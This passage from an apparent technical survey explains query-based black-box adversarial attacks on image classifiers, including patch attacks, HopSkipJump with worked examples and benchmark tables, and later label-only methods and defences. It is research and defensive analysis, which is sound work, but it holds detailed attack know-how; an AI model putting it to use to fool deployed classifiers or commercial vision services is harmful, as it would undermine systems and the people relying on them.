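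A patch of 20 by 20 pixels fooled the ResNet on 79.5 per cent of photographs within 10,000 queries. Sparse-RS had done better with 50 scattered pixels, an eighth as many, so being able to place pixels anywhere helped more than covering a larger area. Targeted attacks with a patch of 40 by 40 pixels succeeded on 55.6 per cent of photographs within 50,000 queries. A white-box attack with a patch of the same size succeeded on 94.8 per cent, so the lack of gradients did limit the attacker here.

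Patch-RS can also make a universal patch without gradients or a substitute model. It scores each proposed patch on 30 photographs, with the patch in random positions, and draws new photographs and positions every 10,000 queries. After 100,000 queries, patches of 50 by 50 pixels made VGG give the chosen label to 70.8 per cent of new photographs, averaged over ten target classes. Patches that Croce and colleagues trained with gradients on a ResNet and transferred to VGG succeeded on at most 3.3 per cent.

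### Irregular pieces and thin strokes

In *IMPACT*, Yang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed square with several irregular pieces. Their attack chooses the number, shape, position and colours of the pieces together. It finds the pieces with differential evolution, the method behind the one-pixel attack, and then refines their colours with a further evolutionary search. A separate step merges nearby regions into connected patches.

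*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler shape, a thin rectangle of one colour at any angle. For untargeted attacks at the 1 per cent setting, each stroke is 24 pixels long and one pixel wide, so about 21 strokes cover 1 per cent of an ImageNet picture. The program first tries 25 random strokes, adds the best one, and repeats. It then removes one stroke at a time and tries 25 replacements, keeping a replacement only if it improves the attack.

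The next table shows success rates at a nominal 1 per cent of the picture's area, after 5,000 and then 10,000 queries:

| Attack | ResNet-50, untargeted | ResNet-50, targeted | ViT-B/16, untargeted | ViT-B/16, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-RS (one square) | 82.4% / 88.2% | 7.6% / 10.8% | 80.2% / 86.2% | 6.2% / 9.2% |
| IMPACT (irregular pieces) | 87.2% / 90.0% | 24.6% / 38.4% | 85.6% / 88.4% | 18.4% / 30.6% |
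| STROKE (thin strokes) | 90.0% / 92.8% | 20.2% / 31.8% | 95.2% / 95.8% | 43.2% / 69.6% |

All three attacks usually produce some wrong label within 5,000 queries, and doubling the budget raises the success rate by at most six percentage points. Producing a chosen label is much harder, and the extra queries help more. The single square does worst throughout. STROKE does best except in targeted attacks on ResNet-50, where IMPACT leads.

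These rankings depend on what "1 per cent" means. Patch-RS changes a square of the same size in every picture, and Gupta and colleagues describe IMPACT as working within a strict pixel budget. STROKE limits only the average coverage across the batch, and stops adding strokes when that average reaches 1 per cent. The average includes pictures it has already fooled. Easy pictures get no more strokes once they are fooled, which holds the average down, so strokes can cover more than 1 per cent of a hard picture.

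If the attack has succeeded on a share s of the batch when the average coverage reaches 1 per cent, the remaining pictures can have an average coverage of up to 1/(1 − s) per cent. This limit is 1.25 per cent when s is 20 per cent, and 10 per cent when s is 90 per cent. The untargeted results are therefore the most doubtful, because untargeted attacks succeed quickly on most pictures.

On VGG-16, the area limit probably never took effect. STROKE fooled all 500 pictures at the 1 per cent setting, with an average of 231 queries. At 25 queries per stroke, that is about ten strokes per picture, or just under half a per cent of the area. The attack could keep adding strokes to the hardest pictures without bringing the average near the limit, unless a separate cap on the number of strokes stopped it.

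Doubling IMPACT's area from 1 to 2 per cent raised its untargeted success by about seven points on both models at 5,000 queries, which gives a rough idea of how much extra area helps. STROKE's lead over IMPACT on ResNet-50 is less than three points, so extra area on the hard pictures could easily explain it. Extra area could also explain STROKE's lead of nearly ten points on ViT-B/16, but less easily.

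The targeted result on ViT-B/16 is more convincing. At 5,000 queries, STROKE succeeded on 43.2 per cent of pictures at the 1 per cent setting, while IMPACT succeeded on 30.2 per cent with twice the area. STROKE had succeeded on fewer than half of the pictures by then, so the average coverage of the rest could hardly have exceeded 1.8 per cent.

The figures for IMPACT and Patch-RS come from IMPACT's own evaluation, which adds uncertainty. When Gupta and colleagues ran Patch-RS with 1 per cent of the area and 10,000 queries, it succeeded on 83.3 per cent of pictures for ResNet-50 instead of 88.2, and on 82.1 per cent for ViT-B/16 instead of 86.2. Both differences are larger than STROKE's lead over IMPACT on ResNet-50.

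STROKE has a clearer advantage in speed. In a direct comparison on ResNet-50 at 2 per cent, it took 0.22 seconds per picture, compared with 0.77 for Patch-RS and 22.5 for IMPACT. At the same setting, it also succeeded on every picture against two ResNet-50 models adversarially trained to resist small L2 or L-infinity changes. It needed fewer queries for these models than for the ordinary one, so the training gave no visible protection against strokes.

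The strokes lost much of their effect when photographed. Gupta and colleagues photographed attacked pictures with a phone, straight on from 20 centimetres away. STROKE's success rate fell from 99 per cent on the original files to 46 per cent on the photographs, while IMPACT's fell from 85 to 52 per cent. A camera tends to blend a line one or two pixels wide into its surroundings, which may be why STROKE did worse than IMPACT on the photographs despite doing better on the files.

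## HopSkipJump: finding a close adversarial image from labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels learns almost nothing from small changes to an ordinary image. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which instead starts with an image that the model already misclassifies, however different it looks, and moves it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. The image stays near the decision boundary, where small changes can switch the label, so each query gives useful information.

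### The Boundary Attack

For an untargeted attack, the program starts with an image of random pixel values and draws a new one if the model gives it the correct label. For a targeted attack, it starts with a picture that the model assigns to the target class. In each step, the program moves the image a short way in a random direction that keeps its distance from the original the same, then moves it slightly towards the original. If the model still gives a wrong label (or, in a targeted attack, the target label), the program keeps the new image. Otherwise it discards the new image and tries another direction.

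The program adjusts the length of its steps as it runs. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of all sideways steps should stay on the wrong side of it. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for how sharply the boundary curves there, and the program shortens them. It adjusts the step towards the original image in a similar way and stops when that step is close to zero.

Brendel and colleagues tested the Boundary Attack on 250 ImageNet photographs. On ResNet-50, the median change was about 0.08 grey levels per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. Two white-box attacks, which use the model's gradients, had medians of 0.07 (DeepFool) and 0.12 (Carlini and Wagner). The Boundary Attack's changes were therefore about as small, but it ran the model about 1.2 million times per image, while DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes. At the rate Google's image service allowed in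 2019, 1.2 million queries would take about 11 hours.

An attacker who only wants a change that people won't notice can stop much sooner. In one targeted example, the program started with a picture of a Dalmatian and moved it towards a photograph of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people would see only the cat, but the model still classified the image as a Dalmatian.

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one for brand names and one for celebrities, using only the top label. These were harder to fool than the ImageNet models. A few of the changes were as small as those for ImageNet, but most were roughly 8 to 25 grey levels per value, which left slightly visible noise in some pictures.

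The Boundary Attack discards its failed steps, which account for many of its queries to the classifier. But a failed step leads back towards the correct class, so the opposite direction probably leads further into the wrong one. HopSkipJump, by Chen and colleagues, uses the labels from many small steps, including failed ones, to choose one larger step.

### The algorithm

HopSkipJump needs one yes-or-no answer from each query. Let φ(x) be +1 if image x achieves the attacker's goal (any wrong label, or the target label) and −1 if it doesn't. The original image is x*. Each round, numbered t, has three stages:

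1. **Find the boundary.** The program searches the straight line between the current adversarial image and the original. It tests the midpoint, keeps the half of the line on which the label switches, and repeats. The result, x_t, lies just on the adversarial side of the boundary.
2. **Estimate a direction.** The program draws B random directions u_1 to u_B, each of length 1. It moves x_t by a tiny distance δ in each direction and records the label. It then averages the directions, giving a plus sign to those that stayed adversarial and a minus sign to those that didn't:

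   g = (1/B) · Σ φ(x_t + δu_b) · u_b

3. **Take a step.** The program moves x_t in the direction of g by the distance between x_t and the original, divided by √t. If the new image isn't adversarial, the program halves the step and tries again until it is.

The next round starts from this new image. After the last round, the program searches for the boundary once more and returns the result.

The direction g approximates the gradient of the adversarial margin, which is how far the attacker's class leads the others. In an untargeted attack, the margin is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. Following the gradient takes the image into the adversarial region by the shortest route. The attacker never sees the margin but can tell its sign from the label. That is enough here because the margin is zero on the boundary, so a small move gives +1 if it raises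 the margin and −1 if it lowers it.

The version for L-infinity distance differs in two ways. It uses only the sign of each entry in g, so every colour value moves by the same amount. Its boundary search also limits how far each colour value can differ from the original, and shrinks that limit as it goes.

The paper contradicts itself about where the attack starts. Its description of the algorithm says that an untargeted attack starts with an image from the target class and a targeted attack with a noisy image. This is backwards, since an untargeted attack has no target class. In the experiments, the untargeted attack mixed the original with more and more random noise until the model misclassified it, and the targeted attack started with a randomly chosen picture of the target class. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.hop_skip_jump_attack*, an open-source implementation,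 also starts targeted attacks from a target image. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of 20 attacks, describes adding noise until the model gives the desired label. That works well for untargeted attacks, but noise is unlikely to produce one particular label out of a thousand.

Most of these ideas are older than modern image classifiers. *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2021) traces them to research from 1997 onwards on removing digital watermarks, where an attacker has a detector that reports only whether a picture contains the hidden mark. Attackers already used binary search to reach the detector's boundary and estimated the gradient there. *SurFree* describes HopSkipJump as very similar to one such method, the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack.

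### One round with two pixels

An image with only two grey pixels, of brightness a and b, can be plotted as a point (a, b). Suppose the model labels the image "dog" when 0.6a + 0.8b is greater than 0.5 and "cat" otherwise. The boundary between the labels is a straight line perpendicular to the direction (0.6, 0.8). The original image is (0.1, 0.1), a cat. The nearest point on the boundary is 0.36 away, but the attacker doesn't know this.

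The attack starts at (1.0, 0.1), which the model labels "dog". The model labels (0.55, 0.1), the midpoint between this image and the original, "cat", so the boundary lies between the midpoint and the starting image. The next test, at (0.775, 0.1), gives "dog". Further halving leads to (0.7, 0.1), which is 0.6 from the original.

The program now tries four random directions from there:

| Direction | Label | Sign | Contribution |
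|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | dog | +1 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | dog | +1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, −1) | cat | −1 | (0, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | cat | −1 | (1, 0) |
| Average | | | (0.3, 0.6) |

The average points about 10 degrees away from the true direction, (0.6, 0.8). In the first round, the step is as long as the distance to the original, 0.6, and takes the image to (0.97, 0.64). This point is farther from the original, at a distance of 1.02, but well inside the "dog" region. The program then searches along the line from there to the original and finds the boundary at (0.43, 0.30). One round has shortened the distance to the original from 0.6 to 0.39, and the shortest possible is 0.36.

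### How a poor estimate can still help

The estimated direction is far less accurate in a real picture. A 224-by-224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, and a random direction in so many dimensions is almost at right angles to the gradient. In *QEBA*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) calculated how closely the estimate matches the gradient, measured by the cosine of the angle between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). With 100 probes on an image of this size, the expected cosine is about 0.02, an angle of nearly 89 degrees.

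Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, give a formula that leads to the same result. For n probes exactly on the boundary of a model with d input values, it simplifies to

expected cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + π(d − 1)/(2n))

With 100 probes, this gives 0.27 on the 28-by-28 greyscale digits of MNIST, 0.14 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on ImageNet. Raising the ImageNet figure to 0.5 would take about 79,000 probes.

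Even a cosine of 0.02 is useful early in the attack, because the starting image is also in a very poor direction from the original. Suppose the current image is on a flat boundary, 40 from the original, while the nearest point on that boundary is only 0.4 from the original. A step of 40 with a cosine of 0.02 moves the image 0.8 past the boundary, measured at right angles to it. The image is now 1.2 from the original in that direction and about 57 away in total. The boundary search can then cut the total distance to a third, about 19, which is less than half the distance before the step.

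Later rounds gain less because the line from the original to the current image already points more directly at the boundary. In a long step, the harm from the sideways part would then outweigh the small gain from the forward part. The step therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, and the number of probes grows with √t.

### The baseline and the probe size

The boundary search never ends exactly on the boundary. Because the program keeps an image slightly on the adversarial side, more than half of the probes may come back as +1. Suppose 70 out of 100 do. The average of the signs is then 0.4, and the estimate contains 0.4 times the average of all the random directions, which is pure noise. To remove it, Chen and colleagues subtract the average sign, φ̄, from every sign:

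ĝ = 1/(B − 1) · Σ (φ(x_t + δu_b) − φ̄) · u_b

In this example, the 70 adversarial probes get a weight of 0.6 instead of 1, and the other 30 get −1.4 instead of −1, so the weights add up to zero. Chen and colleagues prove that this baseline reduces the variance of the estimate when the expected average sign is large compared with 1/√B. With 100 probes, 1/√B is 0.1, which corresponds to a split of 55 to 45. When the split is closer to even, there is little noise for the baseline to remove.

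The probe size δ also matters. If δ is too large, the boundary may curve noticeably within reach of the probes. If it is too small compared with the image's remaining distance from the boundary, almost every probe returns the same label. Chen and colleagues set δ to the current distance from the original divided by d. For the L2 version, they stop the boundary search when the remaining interval is d^(−3/2) of the line, which brings the image close enough to the boundary for probes of this size.

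These probes are extremely small. For an ImageNet picture at a distance of 40 from the original, δ is about 0.0003, or less than a thousandth of a grey level per value. Chen and colleagues keep values between 0 and 1 but don't mention rounding them. An ordinary image file stores whole grey levels, so rounding would erase almost all of the probe, and an attacker who must upload such files needs larger probes. This may not be a serious obstacle, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that HopSkipJump worked about equally well with probes several orders of magnitude larger.

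### What the theorems guarantee

Chen and colleagues prove one theorem about the direction and another about where the search ends. The first concerns the expected estimate, meaning the average over infinitely many sets of probes. If the current image lies exactly on the boundary, the cosine between this average and the true gradient is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²)

Here ∇S is the gradient of the adversarial margin, ‖∇S‖ is its length, and L measures how quickly the gradient changes from place to place. As δ shrinks, the bound approaches 1, so the estimate's systematic directional error approaches zero. Because the bound depends on δ times d, larger images need smaller probes. The theorem limits only systematic error, so a single estimate from 100 probes can still be almost at right angles to the gradient, as the calculation by Li and colleagues shows.

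The convergence theorem assumes that the attacker knows the exact gradient, which a label-only attacker never does. It also assumes two classes, a smooth margin and a gradient that doesn't vanish on the boundary. The step must be the current distance times t^(−q), with q strictly between 1/2 and 1. Let r_t be the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the line from the original to x_t. Then

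0 ≤ 1 − r_t ≤ c · t^(q−1)

for some constant c. With q = 0.6, for example, the bound after 50 rounds is about a fifth of its value after one. HopSkipJump itself uses q = 1/2, which is just outside the range of the theorem. In a test on CIFAR-10, this choice did better than constant steps, steps that shrank faster and steps that shrank only with the distance.

When r_t reaches 1, the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle. This meeting point is called a stationary point, and it need not be the nearest adversarial image. If the images labelled "cat" filled a circle and the original were off-centre, the line would meet the circle at a right angle at both the nearest and the farthest point. A more irregular boundary can have many points that are closer to the original than their immediate surroundings but not the closest overall. Brendel and colleagues saw this when they ran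 the Boundary Attack ten times on the same image. Each run ended in one of two places, both about equally far from the original. Chen and colleagues warn that a targeted HopSkipJump attack may get trapped much farther from the original, because it starts from an arbitrary picture.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) say in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* that attacks which follow the boundary, including HopSkipJump, have no convergence guarantee. This is correct for the form of HopSkipJump that someone with only labels can run.

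### Where the queries go

HopSkipJump uses 100√t probes in round t, so the first round takes 100, the fourth 200 and the 50th about 707. The boundary search adds more queries for larger images. On ImageNet, it must halve an interval 26 times to reach a width of d^(−3/2), about 1 in 58 million. Checking each step takes at least one more query.

The first five rounds therefore take 838 probes and about 135 other queries, nearly all of a 1,000-query budget. A budget of 5,000 queries allows about 16 rounds, 20,000 about 42, and 25,000 about 50. Over 50 rounds, estimating directions takes roughly 95 per cent of all queries.

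The image gets no closer to the original while the program collects these probes. Maho and colleagues, whose own attack doesn't estimate a gradient, show that the distance falls in steps separated by long plateaus. They also argue that using more probes for each estimate doesn't speed up the attack overall, because smaller batches give less progress per round but allow more rounds.

One practical advantage of large batches is that an attacker can send all the probes in a round to the model together, since they don't depend on each other. With the Boundary Attack, the attacker has to wait for each result before choosing the next step.

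### Distances reached in 2019

HopSkipJump has an adversarial image from the start, so the useful measure of its progress is how close that image gets to the original within the query budget, not the number of wrong labels. Chen and colleagues measured this distance on 100 ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. The table gives the median L2 distance and, in brackets, the equivalent change in grey levels per colour value. The bracketed figure is the distance divided by the square root of 150,528, then multiplied by 255.

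| Goal | Queries | HopSkipJump | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 1,000 | 9.75 (6.4) | 36.86 (24.2) |
| Untargeted | 5,000 | 2.30 (1.5) | 31.95 (21.0) |
| Untargeted | 20,000 | 0.84 (0.55) | 2.71 (1.8) |
| Targeted | 1,000 | 71.99 (47.3) | 87.49 (57.5) |
| Targeted | 5,000 | 38.79 (25.5) | 82.91 (54.5) |
| Targeted | 20,000 | 10.95 (7.2) | 40.92 (26.9) |

For both goals, HopSkipJump gets slightly closer with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack does with 20,000. The difference is even larger when queries are few. The Boundary Attack is barely closer after 5,000 queries than after 1,000.

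An untargeted change of 0.55 levels per value is far too small to see. Saving the picture as an ordinary file would also round much of the change away, which might restore the correct label. The figures for 1,000 and 5,000 queries are more useful for judging what an attacker could do with uploaded files, though rounding could affect those too.

Targeted attacks need many more queries. After 1,000 queries, the typical image still differs from the original by 47 levels per value, so it would look much like the picture the attack started from. After 20,000, the median distance is still 13 times that of the untargeted attack. Chen and colleagues report that inconspicuous targeted changes on ImageNet need tens of thousands of queries, and the attack was still improving at their limit of 25,000.

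Smaller images are easier to attack. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the median untargeted distance was 0.56 after 1,000 queries and 0.21 after 5,000, or about 2.6 and 1 levels per color value. A targeted attack reached 0.41 after 5,000 queries and 0.21 after 20,000. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack averaged 0.33 for targeted attacks, so a few thousand labels can nearly make up for not having the gradient on small images.

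On ImageNet, HopSkipJump doesn't match Carlini and Wagner's method, at least for targeted attacks. Their method reached a distance of 0.96, about a tenth of HopSkipJump's distance after 20,000 queries. Chen and colleagues say that HopSkipJump achieves comparable results with 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but they compare an untargeted HopSkipJump attack with a targeted attack, a much easier test for HopSkipJump.

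The L-infinity version also improved on earlier attacks. With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, it kept every pixel value within 8 levels of the original for about 70 per cent of images, which took the Boundary Attack 20,000 queries. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the largest change to any pixel value in the median image fell from about 15 levels after 1,000 queries to 2 after 20,000.

Researchers have since found attacks that need fewer queries, but HopSkipJump remains a standard baseline. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) both compare against it.

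### Why hiding the gradient doesn't help

Some defences rely on gradient masking, and defensive distillation is the best-known example. The defender trains a network with its logits divided by a number T, called the temperature, before softmax turns them into probabilities. The defender then trains a second network to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and deploys it with T set to 1.

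Suppose the logits are divided by T = 20 during training, and the network gives "cat" a logit of 40 and "dog" a logit of 0. The divided logits are 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 88 and 12 per cent. When the trained network is used, the logits are not divided, and the probability of "dog" is about 4 × 10^(−18). Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the probability of "cat" to exactly 1, so the gradient of the loss becomes zero and gives an attack no direction in which to change the image. This cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Carlini and Wagner later restored it to almost 100 per cent by using the gradient of the logits instead.

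Scaling all the logits by the same positive number never changes which is largest, so the scaling in defensive distillation doesn't affect an attack that uses only labels. Training the second network can move the decision boundary, but Brendel and colleagues found only moderate effects. The Boundary Attack needed changes about 8 per cent larger on a distilled MNIST network than on an ordinary one, and about 50 per cent larger on a distilled CIFAR-10 network. The fast gradient sign method failed on both distilled networks.

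Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on several defended MNIST models. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3, or about 77 grey levels, which is easy to see but usually leaves a digit readable. On a distilled model, the attack succeeded on 86 per cent of images with 1,000 queries and 99 per cent with 50,000. On an adversarially trained model, it succeeded on only 11.0 per cent with 50,000 queries, leaving a robust accuracy of 87.6 per cent.

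Adversarial training helps the model resist the attack by moving the boundary away from the images, so fewer of them have an adversarial neighbour within the limit. The basic iterative method, a white-box attack similar to projected gradient descent, succeeded on 7.4 per cent of images for the same model. HopSkipJump's figure is only slightly higher, which suggests that the model's resistance doesn't come mainly from a hidden gradient, though the comparison covers only one kind of change on very simple pictures.

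HopSkipJump can attack a model that has no useful gradient. Chen and colleagues turned every MNIST pixel black or white and classified the result with a random forest, a collection of decision trees. When pixels above a brightness of 0.1 became white, HopSkipJump found an adversarial version within an L2 distance of 3 for about 96 per cent of images after 1,000 queries. With the cut-off at 0.5, most pixels needed a much larger change to flip. HopSkipJump then took 3,000 queries to reach a median distance of 3, while the Boundary Attack's median distance was still 5 after 25,000 queries.

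### Random answers and missing ones

Randomness disrupts HopSkipJump more than a hidden gradient does. On MNIST, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured the distance from the original image to the boundary in the direction of the attack's final image, using L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of values. The median rose from 0.006 to 0.022 when they changed the label at random in 1 out of 20 queries, and to 0.036 when they changed it in 1 out of 10.

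The boundary search is especially fragile, because a single wrong label makes the program discard the half of the line that contains the boundary. If each of 26 labels has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 74 per cent. When 5 per cent of labels were wrong, querying every image three times and taking the majority label brought the distance back to 0.007, but required roughly three times as many queries.

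Chen and colleagues had more success against region-based classification, a defence that labels many random points around the image and returns the most common label. HopSkipJump succeeded on 82 per cent of MNIST images within the 0.3 limit after 2,000 queries. The majority vote makes the label stable except near the boundary, whereas the random errors that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues studied could occur anywhere. Even so, Chen and colleagues had to make the boundary search much coarser to keep the attack stable.

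Randomising the labels is also a weak defence against an attacker who expects it. PopSkipJump, a version of HopSkipJump by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, estimates how noisy the labels are and adjusts its number of queries accordingly. With 5 or 10 per cent of labels wrong, its median distance from the original image stayed at 0.006. It also got past defences that add noise to the image, crop and resize it at random, or switch off random parts of the network, although very noisy models could require a million queries.

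Withholding answers for images near the decision boundary might protect a service better, because HopSkipJump needs those answers. Chen and colleagues suggest limiting queries near the boundary or returning "unknown" when the model's confidence is low, but they tested neither.

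## Later label-only attacks and defences against repeated queries

HopSkipJump uses most of its queries to estimate which way to move. Later label-only attacks are designed to get more information from each query, or to start so close to the decision boundary that they need fewer. The fastest now fool an ordinary ImageNet classifier on more than half of the pictures within 50 queries. Needing fewer queries matters for defence because one group of defences relies on limiting, confusing or detecting long runs of queries.

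### Searching over directions

OPT, an attack from 2019, searches over directions from the original image, whereas HopSkipJump updates an adversarial image. For a direction θ, let g(θ) be the distance from the original image at which the label first changes. The attacker looks for the direction with the smallest g(θ). Standard optimisation methods can work on g(θ) because, unlike the label, it usually changes smoothly as the direction turns. However, Ma and colleagues explain that each value of g(θ) takes a binary search, and estimating a gradient takes many values.

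Sign-OPT (2020) replaces most of these searches with single queries. In the two-pixel picture from the HopSkipJump example, the original is at (0.1, 0.1) and the label is "dog" wherever 0.6a + 0.8b exceeds 0.5. The boundary is 0.6 away in the direction (1, 0). To check whether the direction (0.96, 0.28) is better, OPT would search for the boundary there and find it at 0.45. Sign-OPT tests only the point 0.6 away in the new direction. The model labels it "dog", so the boundary must be nearer than 0.6, but the attacker doesn't learn how much nearer. Sign-OPT typically tests 200 random tilts like this and combines the signs into one estimate.

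That estimate is no more accurate than HopSkipJump's. Ma and colleagues give a formula for the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient, which is about √(2q/πd) for q random tilts in an image with d values. For 200 tilts and a 224-by-224 colour image, this is 0.03, the same as for HopSkipJump with 200 probes.

RayS (2020), designed for L-infinity limits, searches for a pattern of plus and minus signs instead of estimating a gradient. It changes every value in the image by the same amount, and the signs determine whether each value goes up or down. It starts with all plus signs, then flips the signs of the whole image, each half, each quarter and so on, keeping a flip whenever it brings the boundary closer.

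For example, suppose a linear model looks at four grey pixels with weights of 2, 1, −1 and −3, and the label changes once the score has risen by 0.35:

| Signs | Rise in score | r needed |
|---|---|---|
| + + + + | −1 × r | none works |
| − − − − | 1 × r | 0.35 |
| + + − − | 7 × r | 0.05 |

Two flips are enough to find the best pattern, the same one that the fast gradient sign method would compute from the weights. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* proves more generally that RayS approaches that method's direction, as long as it picks nearly the best block at each stage.

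Real networks rarely have such a convenient layout. In the same paper, among the 2 per cent of values with the largest gradients, runs of equal sign averaged about one value in convolutional networks and two in vision transformers. The image has to be halved almost down to single values to match this pattern. ADBA (2025) keeps the halving but saves queries by testing two candidate flips at the same distance. It compares their boundary distances more closely only if both change the label.

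### Using the shape of the boundary

SurFree and CGBA both work in a plane that contains the original image, the current adversarial image and one new direction. CGBA searches along a semicircle in this plane, from the current adversarial image towards the original. Every other point on the semicircle is closer to the original than the current image is.

In the two-pixel example, the semicircle from (0.7, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.1) crosses the boundary at about (0.32, 0.39), which is 0.36 from the original. This is the shortest possible distance because the boundary is straight and an angle drawn in a semicircle is a right angle, so the line from the original to the crossing point is perpendicular to the boundary. A photograph has a vast number of planes in which to draw such a semicircle, and the best point in one is seldom the best overall, so the attack has to try many. SurFree tries new directions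 without estimating a gradient first, which lets it make progress from the start.

An attack can also save queries by trying only coarse changes. For a 299-by-299 colour picture, it can draw random directions with 9,408 free values (56 × 56 × 3) instead of 268,203. By the cosine formula above, the gradient estimate then aligns about five times better with the part of the gradient that coarse changes can follow.

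### Borrowing a gradient from another model

Prior-OPT, by Ma and colleagues, assumes more access than the other attacks. The attacker sees only labels from the target, but also has white-box access to a substitute model that does a similar task. The attack follows the current direction on the substitute until the substitute's label changes, and computes the gradient there. These steps require no queries to the target.

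The borrowed gradient may be misleading, so the program uses some queries to measure how much the target's boundary distance changes along it. It then weights the borrowed gradient by the result and fills in the rest of the estimate with random tilts. Even a mediocre substitute model can save thousands of queries. If its gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the true gradient, matching that on a 299-by-299 picture would take about 4,200 random tilts.

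Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, added momentum to this approach. Their attack, ARS-OPT, estimates the gradient slightly ahead of the current direction, along the path of its recent moves. PARS-OPT also uses borrowed gradients, and the suffix "-S" marks versions restricted to coarse changes. Xu and colleagues prove that, for an idealised form of the attack, the gap to the best direction shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T rounds, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that g is convex, which rules out separate local minima. Ordinary networks probably don't meet that condition, since the Boundary Attack ended in two different places on the same picture.

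The main test used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and the convolutional network Inception-v4. The table gives the mean L2 distance from the original picture. At this picture size, a distance of 10 corresponds to a change of about 4.9 grey levels per colour value.

| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 2,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.5 | 11.7 | 79.0 | 19.5 |
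| SurFree | 38.5 | 13.8 | 74.9 | 23.2 |
| CGBA-H (coarse changes) | 15.1 | 4.1 | 56.3 | 11.6 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.2 | 8.8 | 65.2 | 16.3 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.6 | 9.3 | 65.5 | 12.7 |
| ARS-OPT-S (coarse changes) | 25.0 | 3.9 | 59.2 | 7.4 |
| Prior-OPT, two substitutes | 13.4 | 3.1 | 42.6 | 18.0 |
| PARS-OPT, two substitutes | 9.9 | 3.1 | 43.9 | 12.3 |

With two substitute models, PARS-OPT gets closer to the original image in 2,000 queries than HopSkipJump does in 10,000. Momentum alone helps little in untargeted attacks on this network, where ARS-OPT ends slightly behind Sign-OPT. Restricting ARS-OPT to coarse changes cuts its distance from the original at 10,000 queries by more than half.

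In targeted attacks, gradients from a substitute model help early on, but after 20,000 queries an attack that uses no substitute gets the best result. One likely reason is that models arrange their classes differently. Ma and colleagues note that a direction that reaches the target class on the attacked model may not reach it on the substitute, so the program has to aim for another class there.

A substitute also helps more when it resembles the target. The two substitutes used against Inception-v4 were Inception-ResNet-v2 and Xception, which are closely related to it. In Xu and colleagues' untargeted attack on a Swin Transformer, the distance from the original image after 2,000 queries was 41.9 without a substitute and 29.3 with a convolutional one. Adding a second, attention-based substitute reduced it to 12.7.

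They also attacked CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. They counted an untargeted attack as successful if the L2 distance was equivalent to at most 8 grey levels per value. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT had succeeded on 19.4 per cent of pictures, ARS-OPT on 30.7 per cent and PARS-OPT with two substitutes on 78.8 per cent.

### A better starting direction

Most attacks start with random noise or, like RayS, with every sign set to plus. DPAttack, introduced in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, chooses its first direction from the picture, without any queries. It measures how strongly the picture varies at each scale, from smooth shading to fine texture, and generates random noise that varies in the same proportions. Networks tend to be most sensitive at the scales where ordinary pictures vary most. On a ResNet-50, the median distance to the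 decision boundary along the first direction was 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.34 for random noise and 0.53 for the all-plus start.

The noise forms patches of equal sign, and DPAttack then flips these patches as units instead of cutting the picture into fixed halves. The next table shows untargeted success on 200 ImageNet pictures, with no value allowed to change by more than 0.05, or about 13 grey levels:

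| Attack | 50 queries | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6% | 15% | 20.5% | 23% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 25% | 89.5% | 97.5% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 93.5% | 99% |
| DPAttack | 55% | 66% | 97.5% | 100% |

The figures for HopSkipJump look too low. In its original tests on a ResNet-50, the median perturbation was already close to this limit after 1,000 queries, so about half the attacks should have succeeded soon afterwards. The comparison with RayS and ADBA is more informative. DPAttack's advantage over them is almost entirely in the first few hundred queries.

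Adversarial training removes much of that advantage. Within 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5 per cent of pictures against an adversarially trained ImageNet model and 21 per cent against a CIFAR-10 one, compared with 44.5 and 20.5 per cent for RayS. With 200 pictures, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

### Why targeted attacks remain difficult

DPAttack is untargeted. A targeted attack needs better information about which direction will work. In the ImageNet test by Yuan and colleagues described earlier, pictures of the target class gave a working direction 10.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for unrelated pictures.

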